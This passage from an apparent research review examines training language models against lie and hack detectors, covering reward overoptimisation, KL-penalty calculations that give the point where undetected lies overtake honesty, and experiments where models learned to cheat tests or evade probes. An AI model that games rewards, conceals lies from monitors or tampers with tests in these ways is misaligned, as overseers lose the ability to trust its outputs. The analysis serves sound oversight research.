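Here a describes the early benefit and b the later damage. Both curves rise, peak and fall. On these curves, best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and the curve then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

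The gold score rises at first because the answers still resemble the ones the proxy learned from, so a better proxy score usually means a better answer. As the language model moves away from those answers, the link weakens and the gold score falls. Noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart) can't explain the fall on its own, because it would only make the gain smaller. The paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart.

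Some of the other results favour the optimists. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so a better measure can withstand more optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, which is some evidence against the fear that more capable models break a given measure sooner. But this compares only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models able to game a measure deliberately. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty, though this result may depend on the training settings.

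Their formula also predicts that replacing the proxy during training would help. If k fresh reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, assuming a and b stay the same each time. The analogous step for a probe is to refit it as training proceeds. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Nanda, who thinks refitting would probably make the training more effective but worries that it would produce models whose representations no probe can easily read.

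The same rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them too. Correcting for answer length, a suspected cause, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Best-of-n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* found that accuracy often rose and then fell when a weak reward model chose among solutions to mathematics problems. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a law that includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The law accounts for 97–99% of the variation in their experiments and allows performance to level off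 as well as decline.

These experiments test a harsher arrangement than a detector penalty because the proxy supplied the whole reward. A coding model trained with a detector penalty also has to pass tests, and the detector's errors don't affect those results. A falling gold score also reflects ordinary loss of quality, not just hidden misbehaviour.

### When a KL penalty helps

A developer might try to stay on the rising part of the curve by keeping the model close to its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this can work depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They treat the reward as true value plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as it does for financial returns, and light-tailed if the chance shrinks at least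 exponentially.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million needs them just once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Almost every response is the same as before, so the true value hardly changes. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

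When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting model and no more true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They claim only that the KL penalty does nothing to exclude these policies, not that training will usually find them.

Light tails give a result that favours the optimists. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then adding pressure by relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. The researchers examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for nonsense text that scored highly. A policy that used their best find 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward for a KL divergence of 13.

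That doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of true value. In their example, a measure is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad responses but makes large errors in both directions for mediocre ones. The measure is unbiased on average and its errors are light-tailed, but the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large errors in their favour, so strong selection brings true value back to average.

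A detector's misses are a more extreme case of this dependence. A miss raises the reward only for responses that misbehave, so the error is largest where true value is low. The reassuring theorem therefore doesn't apply to a detector with a blind spot. This holds even in the coding example, where the reward lies between −1 and 1 and so can't have heavy tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the error, and distinguish cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it does harm. For example, training against a detector would be useless if the flags disappeared but the model still cheated on 20% of attempts, and harmful if cheating rose to 90%.

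### Where the premises can fail

Few people dispute that today's detectors have blind spots. Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of training language models against a detector. Byrnes allows an exception if researchers someday understand a model so well that no bad thoughts could go undetected, but considers this unlikely. The practical question is how much harm the missed misbehaviour could do.

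The argument assumes that hidden misbehaviour earns more than honest work, which is false wherever honest work earns just as much. Under GRPO, if all eight attempts at a problem pass and the detector flags none, every attempt scores the group's average, so the update changes nothing even if one attempt is an undetected hack. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks where a model can easily find an honest policy with a high reward and tasks where no such policy exists. It uses this distinction to explain why some experiments with probes ended in evasion and others didn't. But a tie between honest work and hacking breaks easily. The post describes a coding environment in which a penalty on long outputs was enough to make hardcoding the best-scoring policy. Harder problems can also break the tie.

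Training can't reinforce what the model never does. Byrnes notes in a footnote that, with a penalty on the reward, a plan that deceives without setting off the detector becomes more frequent only if it first occurs by chance.

Byrnes adds that a partial version of the plan may earn some reward, and this weakens the defence considerably. Suppose a concealed hack needs three unusual features, each appearing independently in one attempt in 100. All three appear together once in a million attempts, so a short run will probably never include one. But if each feature alone makes the detector slightly less likely to fire, training can reinforce them one at a time, and each is common enough to appear in almost any run. *The Most Forbidden Technique* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, listed open questions after OpenAI's experiment, including whether models can permanently avoid a rewarded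 strategy by never trying it.

Developers have most control over the premise about duration. They can stop early or raise the KL penalty, and on Gao and colleagues' curves a short run improves true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that this restraint won't last. It compares optimisation to water in a container, which is easy to hold at low pressure, and says the pressure is growing exponentially while people still find and plug the leaks by hand. This is a forecast about the industry, but a developer could in principle keep the pressure on one detector low while training harder on everything else.

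Stopping at the right time is hard. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score, while the proxy score kept rising after true reward began to fall. Developers of real models often have no gold score. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model validate almost anything users told it, including one user's belief in being both a god and a prophet. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update after three days.

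## How much pressure is weak: a worked calculation

In a simple model, training against a detector produces honesty at some settings and concealment at others, and a short formula gives the point where it switches. The model assumes that training continues until it reaches the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Pressure then depends only on the rewards and the penalty's weight, β, and a smaller β means more pressure.

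### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model π₀. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each response y the probability

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the response's reward and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

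To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a divergence, which is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the single best policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) states and proves this result. It was known in control theory by the mid-2000s, and Dymetman thinks researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

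*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, as in ordinary updating. Training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(difference in reward / β).

### Three kinds of answer

Suppose that 90% of a starting model's answers are honest, 9% are lies that the detector catches, and 1% are lies that it misses, so the detector's recall is 90%. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, a caught lie −1 and a missed lie 2, the values Cundy and Gleave used in their experiment with lie detectors.

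At β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.90 by e, 0.09 by 1/e and 0.01 by e². The results are 2.446, 0.033 and 0.074, and dividing each by their sum gives 95.8% honest answers, 1.3% caught lies and 2.9% missed lies. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| β | Honest answers | Caught lies | Missed lies | All lies | Recall on remaining lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
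| 2 | 94.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 67% |
| 1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | 0.0002% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | below 0.0001% | 99.6% | 99.6% | below 0.0001% |

More pressure (lower β) at first reduces lying, from 10% to 4.2% at β = 1, which is about the lowest rate at any β. As β falls further, lying rises again and returns to 10% at a β of about 0.44, where the detector catches fewer than one lie in a hundred.

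A developer who sees only the detector's flags would miss this, because the share of caught lies falls in every row. The average reward would not reveal it either, since it rises steadily from 0.83 before training to almost 2 at β = 0.1.

Missed lies also become more common in every row, even where lying overall declines. At β = 1 the model lies less than half as often as before but tells nearly three times as many missed lies. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a single missed lie can do.

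### The crossover

Since training multiplies the odds by exp(difference in reward / β), missed lies outnumber honest answers once

(reward for a missed lie − reward for honesty) / β > ln(starting share of honesty / starting share of missed lies)

In the example, the reward difference is 1 and the starting ratio is 90. The natural logarithm of 90 is about 4.5, so the crossover comes at β = 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

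Like the KL penalty, the crossover depends on the rarity of missed lies only through its logarithm. If a better detector made missed lies a hundred times rarer, the crossover would fall from 0.22 to 0.11. Halving the extra reward for a missed lie, from 1 to 0.5, would have the same effect. A developer may therefore gain more by increasing the reward for honest work than by improving an already good detector.

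The penalty for a caught lie doesn't appear in the condition. Changing it from −1 to −10 would eliminate caught lies sooner, but missed lies would still overtake honest answers at the same β.

So no value of β is weak or strong in itself. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried values between 0.03 and 0.15 for an ordinary KL penalty with learned reward models. If a missed lie earns 1 more than honesty, all of these values are below the crossover, on the unsafe side. If it earns only 0.1 more, the crossover falls to 0.022 and they are all above it, on the safe side.

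Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, however rare they were at the start. Any protection then has to come from stopping early or from training never finding those responses.

### When missed lies pay no more than honesty

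Now suppose that a missed lie earns 1, the same as an honest answer, so the odds of a missed lie against an honest answer stay at 1 to 90 whatever β is. Lying falls to 2.4% at β = 1 and to 1.1% at β = 0.1, and it does not rise as β falls further. The share of missed lies grows only from 1% to 1.1%, because most of the probability that caught lies lose goes to honest answers. This matches the outcome in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about the nearest policy that always earns the reward.

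If a missed lie earns even slightly less reward than honesty, pressure reduces concealment. When a missed lie earns 0.9, the odds of concealment at β = 0.1 fall to about 1 in 245. So the two sides could agree about how long and how hard developers train but still disagree because they expect different rewards for successful concealment.

Equal rewards are less reassuring in practice, because the formula treats each prompt separately. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by tampering with the files. Both routes passed the tests and earned the same reward. Under the formula, the ratio of cheating to correct solutions should stay the same on any puzzle the model can solve. But in some runs the models switched from correct solutions to cheating. A likely reason is that only cheating earned any reward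 on the puzzles they couldn't solve, and the habit spread to the others.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built this kind of spread into a simulator of reward hacking. The simulator sorts a coding model's attempts into correct, hacking and other, and tracks the probability of each for every prompt. At each step it draws a batch of attempts and updates these probabilities, and what happens on one prompt can change behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model, defined as the point when at least half of its attempts are hacks. For training set-ups the simulator had not seen, its predictions of the typical onset were off by about 11%. These runs had no detector in the reward, but they suggest that a developer should check whether honesty gets as much reward as hacking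 on the hardest prompts, not just on average.

### The same β can apply different amounts of pressure

Developers sometimes reset the reference model partway through training, so that the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at that point instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues show that each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds at β have the same best policy as one round at β/k.

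In the example, the first round at β = 1 cuts lying from 10% to 4.2%, which looks like a success. But if the developer keeps resetting the reference and repeating the round, lying rises to 7.7%, then 18%, 38% and 62%. Every round applies the same weak pressure, and the detector flags less after each one. This makes precise the worry that many weak corrections can add up to a strong one. The calculation assumes that the detector stays the same, though, and refitting it between rounds would change the problem each time.

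Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a summarising model with and without resets, the proxy reward was roughly what the equivalence predicts. But true reward, which they measured with a separate reward model, was much higher with resets. They attribute this to the path training takes with resets, which tends to end in regions where the proxy is more accurate. Two policies with the same proxy reward can therefore exploit the proxy's errors to different degrees, which the formula doesn't capture.

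GRPO also departs from the formula because, in its original form, it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups this amounts to replacing β with β times the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.58 before training but only 0.28 in the policy that the ordinary formula gives at β = 1, mainly because few caught lies remain. The detector's early success therefore roughly halves the effective KL penalty, which leaves the model freer to move towards missed lies.

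GRPO's penalty also behaves differently from the ordinary KL penalty, and the combined effect can be large. Vojnovic and Yun work out the case of two possible answers and very large groups. If one answer earns more than the other, its final share is at least 1/(1 + β²), no matter how rare it was at the start or how small its advantage. If the two earn exactly the same, their shares don't change. At β = 1, a missed lie that earns more than the other answer and starts at 1% ends at about 51%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary formula with a reward difference of 1. At β = 0.04, which they give as the default in a widely used training library, it ends above 99%.

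*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a different treatment of the penalty. It keeps the exponential but replaces the raw reward with the standardised one. The two analyses disagree about the exact final policy, but in both the pressure depends on the spread of rewards as well as on β. Some variants of GRPO, including the one Ackermann and colleagues used, drop the division by the standard deviation, which restores the ordinary reward term.

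### What training never samples

So far the calculation has assumed that training reaches the best policy, but training can't reward behaviour that never occurs. If missed lies start at one in a million, the formula gives them over 99% of the final probability at β = 0.05 and a reward difference of 1, yet a run of 100,000 responses will probably contain none.

The number of samples per prompt matters for a similar reason. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses turns up at least once in 15% of groups of 16 and in 47% of groups of 64. Deng and colleagues varied the group size within this range and found that hacking took over sooner with larger groups. It also took over sooner when the prompts ran from easy to hard.

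Across the 325 training runs, a model's starting rate of hacking was, on its own, a poor guide to how soon half its attempts would be hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Repeated runs with identical settings also reached it at different times, because each run drew different samples early on.

The starting distribution still matters a lot. Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues put straight into reinforcement learning, six never learned to cheat, although cheating would have earned full reward. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, and about 1.2% of the examples happened to contain cheating. Several models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but they started to exploit the tests within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn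 to cheat even after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model they examined most closely also cheated differently from one that had discovered cheating by itself, which suggests that early examples affect how models misbehave as well as how often.

For developers who use a detector, this gives some support to the idea that a model won't learn concealment it never tries. But only around 190 bad examples in a fine-tuning set were enough to remove that protection. They were in the set because the developers kept every example that passed the tests.

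Byrnes suggests that training can reach a rare behaviour through partial versions of it. Whether it does depends on how much reward those versions receive. If the detector catches a half-concealed lie with probability c, the lie's average reward is 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c, which exceeds the honest answer's reward of 1 only if c is below one third. On prompts where the model is mostly honest, a lie that the detector catches half the time therefore scores below average and becomes less common. On prompts where the model mostly lies and gets caught, the average reward is much lower, so the same lie scores above average and becomes more common.

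The size of the penalty therefore matters here, although it doesn't affect the crossover condition. If a caught lie earns −4 instead of −1, a half-concealed lie beats honesty only when the detector catches it less than a sixth of the time. A heavy penalty doesn't change which policy is best, but it can block some of the routes training could take to that policy.

The example treats all missed lies as alike, but some may earn more reward than others. Suppose one missed lie in a hundred has a form that earns 3 instead of 2. At β = 1 this form would still be rare, but at β = 0.1 it would account for more than 99% of the missed lies. Strong pressure therefore tends to narrow a model's answers to whatever form scores best, and Cundy and Gleave found that at very low β their model's answers became repetitive and formulaic. A developer can't predict this from the detector's recall on the original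 lies, because the highest-scoring form may have been too rare to affect that figure.

### A rule for stopping early

A developer who can't rely on β can only control the length of training, and it is hard to recognise the peak of an overoptimisation curve without measuring true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

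They study small simulated environments with a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid an agent has to cross. They describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. To get the policy's total reward, they multiply each entry in the list by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results. A reward function is then a direction in the space of such lists, and a policy earns more reward by moving in that direction.

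Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction. If θ is below 90°, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises true reward. But an action's frequency can't fall below zero, so once training has eliminated an action, training has to change direction. The new direction may lower true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

The rule is to stop when

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance

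If θ is 30°, for example, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos φ times the maximum rate. If φ and θ add up to more than 90°, the step would lower at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, and the developer can't rule out that this is the true one. When θ is 30°, this happens once φ passes 60°, where cos φ falls below one half.

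The three kinds of answer (honest answers, caught lies and missed lies) make a small test case. If the true reward is 1 for honesty and −1 for any lie, the angle between it and the proxy, the reward with the detector, is about 79°. Training along the proxy's direction moves probability from caught lies to the other two kinds, with four fifths going to missed lies and one fifth to honest answers. When no caught lies are left, 91.8% of answers are honest and 8.2% are missed lies. After that, the proxy can rise only if honest answers turn into missed lies, and it rises at about 33% of the maximum rate. The stopping rule requires 98%, so training stops. Lying has fallen from 10% to 8.2%, but further training would raise it to 100%.

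Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as reward could fall for at least one reward function within the angle. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

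The guarantee depends on the developer knowing an upper limit on θ. If the true angle is larger than that limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The proof that the stopping point is the best available also assumes that the proxy rises by less with each further unit of distance. If that assumption is false, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a worse point than necessary. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so a developer would have to estimate the frequencies from samples, which may be expensive and noisy, according to the paper.

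When a detector has an unknown blind spot, the angle is the hardest quantity to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using a costly but reliable check, such as expert judgement. But the angle gives every action the same weight, no matter how rarely the policy takes it. In the example, it is 79° whether missed lies start at 1% of answers or at one in a million. At one in a million, experts who check a few thousand answers would probably never see a missed lie.

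## Lie detectors in preference training: how much recall is enough

A detector's recall on a model's original lies doesn't settle how the model will behave after training, but Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how the two are related. They ran the same training with one probe set to different thresholds and counted how often each finished model lied. High recall produced mostly honest models, while below a certain level of recall the models lied in almost every answer. That level is well above the recall at which, by simple arithmetic, honesty should start to earn more reward than lying, but well below the recall that the formula for the best policy would require.

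### DolusChat and the simulated reviewers

Cundy and Gleave's dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 simulated conversations generated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each gives an AI assistant several pieces of background, at least one of them sensitive, followed by a user's question and two possible answers. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it.

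They set aside 5% of the pairs for the probe, using 2,925 to fit it and 325 to choose its threshold. They kept another 5% to test the finished models and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training.

Somebody has to mark the better answer in each of those pairs, and here a formula stands in for the cheap and expensive reviewers. With the rewards from the three-answer example (1 for the truth, 2 for a missed lie and −1 for a flagged one), the lie wins the comparison with probability

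P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

The formula gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. The paper reports 5% for a flagged lie, which is what the formula gives for rewards of 2 and −1 instead of 1 and −1. Cundy and Gleave call the scheme SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors).

A lie detector is attractive because it reduces the number of expensive reviews needed. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and a developer uses a cheap probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Cundy and Gleave estimate that labelling 120,000 answers would then take about 18,000 expensive reviews, including those needed to find examples for the probe. The average reward for a lie would be −0.4. If the developer spread the same 18,000 reviews at random, it would be roughly 1.5, which is higher than the reward for a truthful answer. The comparison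 assumes that the model doesn't adapt to the probe.

### GRPO and DPO

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms. One of them, GRPO, learns from scored answers that the policy itself generates, so they first trained a reward model on the labelled pairs to do the scoring. The policy then generated 150,000 answers over a run, in groups of eight per question.

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training. It relies on the same relation that gives the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response's reward equals β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so training can fit the policy directly to the labels by minimising

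−ln σ( β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In theory, both algorithms lead to the same best policy. But DPO learns from two fixed answers per question, so it gets no information about how a third answer would have scored.

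### Honest above the switch, deceptive below it

With GRPO and β at 0.1, more than 85% of answers were lies once the probe's recall fell below roughly 70–75%, though an appendix to the paper puts the threshold nearer 60%. A model trained against the probe at 95% recall lied in 8% of its answers, and one trained at 57% recall lied in 93%.

These rates don't depend on the probe, because GPT-4o judged each answer against the background. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in about 22% of its answers, so training at 95% recall appears to have removed many of its lies rather than hiding them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so its error rate is about as large as the 8% it measured.

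Below the switch, the result was concealment, with nearly all the lies passing the probe at the threshold used in training. The probe read the original model's activations, not the trained model's, so only a change in the text could have lowered its scores.

With DPO, lying stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall and rose gradually as recall fell. One model, trained at 82% recall, lied in 15% of its answers. In the labels, a lie wins a share of comparisons equal to

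73% − 61% × recall

which is 23% at that recall. Cundy and Gleave found that DPO stayed much closer to this straight line than GRPO did. They infer that DPO picks up how often lies win but may be largely unable to learn which lies win.

A developer who chooses DPO for this reason will probably end up with a worse model, because algorithms that learn from a model's own attempts generally produce better ones. Exploration during training helps the model find better honest answers as well as lies that the detector misses.

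### Why recall of one third is not enough

A model that lies in every answer, without favouring any kind of lie, earns 2 − 3 × recall on average, by the same calculation as for a half-concealed lie. The truth earns 1, so honesty should earn more whenever recall is above one third. At 57% recall, indiscriminate lying would earn only 0.29.

But training can change which lies a model tells. If a share u of its lies go unflagged, the average reward for a lie is 3u − 1, which exceeds the reward for honesty once u passes two thirds. At 57% recall, 43% of the lies in the data already go unflagged, so a moderate shift towards such lies is enough to make lying more rewarding than honesty. After training, almost none of the model's lies triggered the probe, so the average reward for a lie would have been close to 2.

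This explains why the switch comes above one third, but it makes the honest models harder to explain. At 91% recall, training could still favour missed lies, and a β of 0.1 should have been far too small to prevent that. With the same rewards, the same β and 90% recall, the three-answer example ended with 99.6% missed lies. For a model that starts with 22% lies, honest answers would remain more common than missed lies only if recall exceeded 99.98%.

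The likely reason is that the policy is trained on a reward model's estimates of the rewards 2, 1 and −1, learned from noisy labels, rather than on the rewards themselves. How the reward model scores missed lies depends on how well it learns to distinguish them from flagged lies. If it learned nothing about the difference, it would give all lies the same score, and lies would outscore the truth only if they won more than half of all comparisons, which requires recall below about 38%. If it learned the difference perfectly, the calculation above would apply, and almost any blind spot in the detector would be enough for missed lies to outscore the truth. Real reward models fall somewhere between, and higher recall gives them fewer missed lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 pairs, there are about 18,700 missed lies at 68% recall but only about 5,300 at 91%.

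Cundy and Gleave tested part of this explanation with a second reward model trained on the true reward of each answer instead of the noisy preferences. With this reward model, policies trained with GRPO became deceptive at about 75% probe recall instead of 60%. At 88% recall, the new reward model correctly identified about 35% of the lies the probe missed, and the policy's lying rate was around 25%. At 70% recall, it identified about 55% of the missed lies, and the lying rate was around 90%.

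They doubt that such a modest gain in the reward model's accuracy could produce such a large jump by itself. One possible explanation is that GRPO may need only one kind of lie that reliably scores above the truth, since the policy can produce more and more of it, even if the reward model doesn't recognise most missed lies.

If this account is right, no single level of recall is safe in general, because the outcome depends on the number of missed lies in the data as well as their share. With ten times as many pairs, 91% recall would leave about 53,000 missed lies, nearly three times as many as 68% recall left in this experiment. Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the recall a developer needs.

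### The KL penalty and the threshold

The KL penalty mattered much more at 68% recall than at 91%. At 68%, about 90% of the models' answers were lies the detector missed when β was below 0.05, and lying fell as β rose. This difference also fits the reward-model explanation, because a weak penalty does no harm if the reward model hasn't learned to prefer missed lies. With DPO at about 90% recall, lying stayed below 10% however small β was.

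The two recall levels come from the same probe at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. Among 58,500 honest answers, those rates produce about 59 and 585 false alarms. The looser threshold also flags more lies, which cost extra to review. But a developer who tightens the threshold to save money could move from a setting where honesty is fairly secure to one where it depends on β.

Lies that a detector misses at one threshold may be caught at a lower one. The model trained at 57% recall told lies that scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers do. A lower threshold on the same probe would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have produced more false positives. This suggests that training lowered the lies' scores only as far as needed to earn the reward.

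The check works less well on a mostly honest model. The DPO model trained at 82% recall also gave answers with raised scores, but 85% of its answers were truthful, so a lower threshold would have produced many false alarms.

### Larger models

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest when the detector's recall was above 90%, and size had no clear effect at lower recall. Greater size could have helped, because larger models' activations make better probes, or hurt, because their reward models may learn the detector's blind spot sooner.

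In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, so that models of different sizes would move about equally far from their reference models. At 99% recall, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% in the largest. For Llama, the downward trend was robust at 80% recall and above, even without the largest model, which they trained only once. The trend for Qwen was similar but noisier, and was not statistically significant at 70% recall or lower.

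The study counts a lie as "undetected" if the probe scores it below 0.999, whatever threshold was used during labelling. A probe set to catch 99% of lies probably flags many answers below that score, so some of the 14% may be lies it would have caught at its training threshold. The fixed cut-off makes the models comparable, but it doesn't measure the share of lies that the probe would miss at the threshold used in training.

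Much of the improvement with model size was already present before reinforcement learning. The smallest original models lied in about 80% of answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. In a statistical analysis across their experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's rate of undetected lying and the strength of the reward model's preference for missed lies over honest answers both predicted how much undetected lying remained at the end. The two effects were of similar size in most set-ups. The result is still encouraging at recall of 90% or more, where the larger models ended with less undetected lying than their reference models had.

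The same study supports the idea that recall works through the reward model. As recall rose, reward models became less likely to score a missed lie above an honest answer, and the policies trained on them lied less. The study supports the concern about larger reward models only at recall of 80% and below, where they preferred missed lies more strongly than smaller ones did. At higher recall, size made no significant difference.

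With a detector at 70% recall, reinforcement learning still raised the share of answers in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama lied from 47% to 74%. A rise of that size requires a KL divergence of at least 0.15, so if the study's limit on divergence applies to whole answers, the increase in lying accounts for all the divergence it allowed.

Those figures come from a stricter judge than the one in the earlier paper. With the earlier instructions, GPT-4o would have put the trained model's lying rate at 57.5% instead of 74%. A human reviewer read the 33 answers that the two versions classified differently and agreed with the stricter version on 28, mostly because the earlier version classified misleading omissions as truthful. The original experiment therefore probably understated lying, particularly in models that had learned to evade the probe.

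### Detectors trained on other data

In the experiments so far, the probe's training examples came from the same dataset as the conversations it checked. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and have to train the probe on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried training it on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and on 612 simple true or false statements.

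At high recall, the probes trained on other data left about as much undetected deception as the original probe. But they flagged far more honest answers. At 90% recall, Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates:

| Model | Probe trained on DolusChat | Probe trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

For every 1,000 honest answers from Qwen, expensive reviewers would have to check at least 430 instead of 19, so the scheme would no longer save much. A similar problem arose when the probe was trained on pre-written answers but used on answers the model wrote itself. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

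A variant called SOLiD-Defer avoids the expensive reviews by giving every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is true. This saves 48,600 reviews on a set of 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers if the probe has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. However, false positives can then affect training. If the probe flags both the truthful answer and the lie in a pair, the label is random, and if it flags only the truthful one, the lie is almost certain to be labelled as the preferred answer.

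Cundy and Gleave's early test of this variant produced mostly honest models at 80–90% recall, but lying rose again above 90%, with one model lying much more than the rest. They suggested that the false positives might have given the reward model extra information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this increase. Their models ended with about 10–20% undetected deception at 90% recall or more, similar to the results under the standard scheme. This held even with a probe trained on MASK that flagged roughly half the honest answers. They suspect that clearly honest answers still earned more on average than borderline ones, but they didn't test that explanation.

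### How far the recall figures carry over

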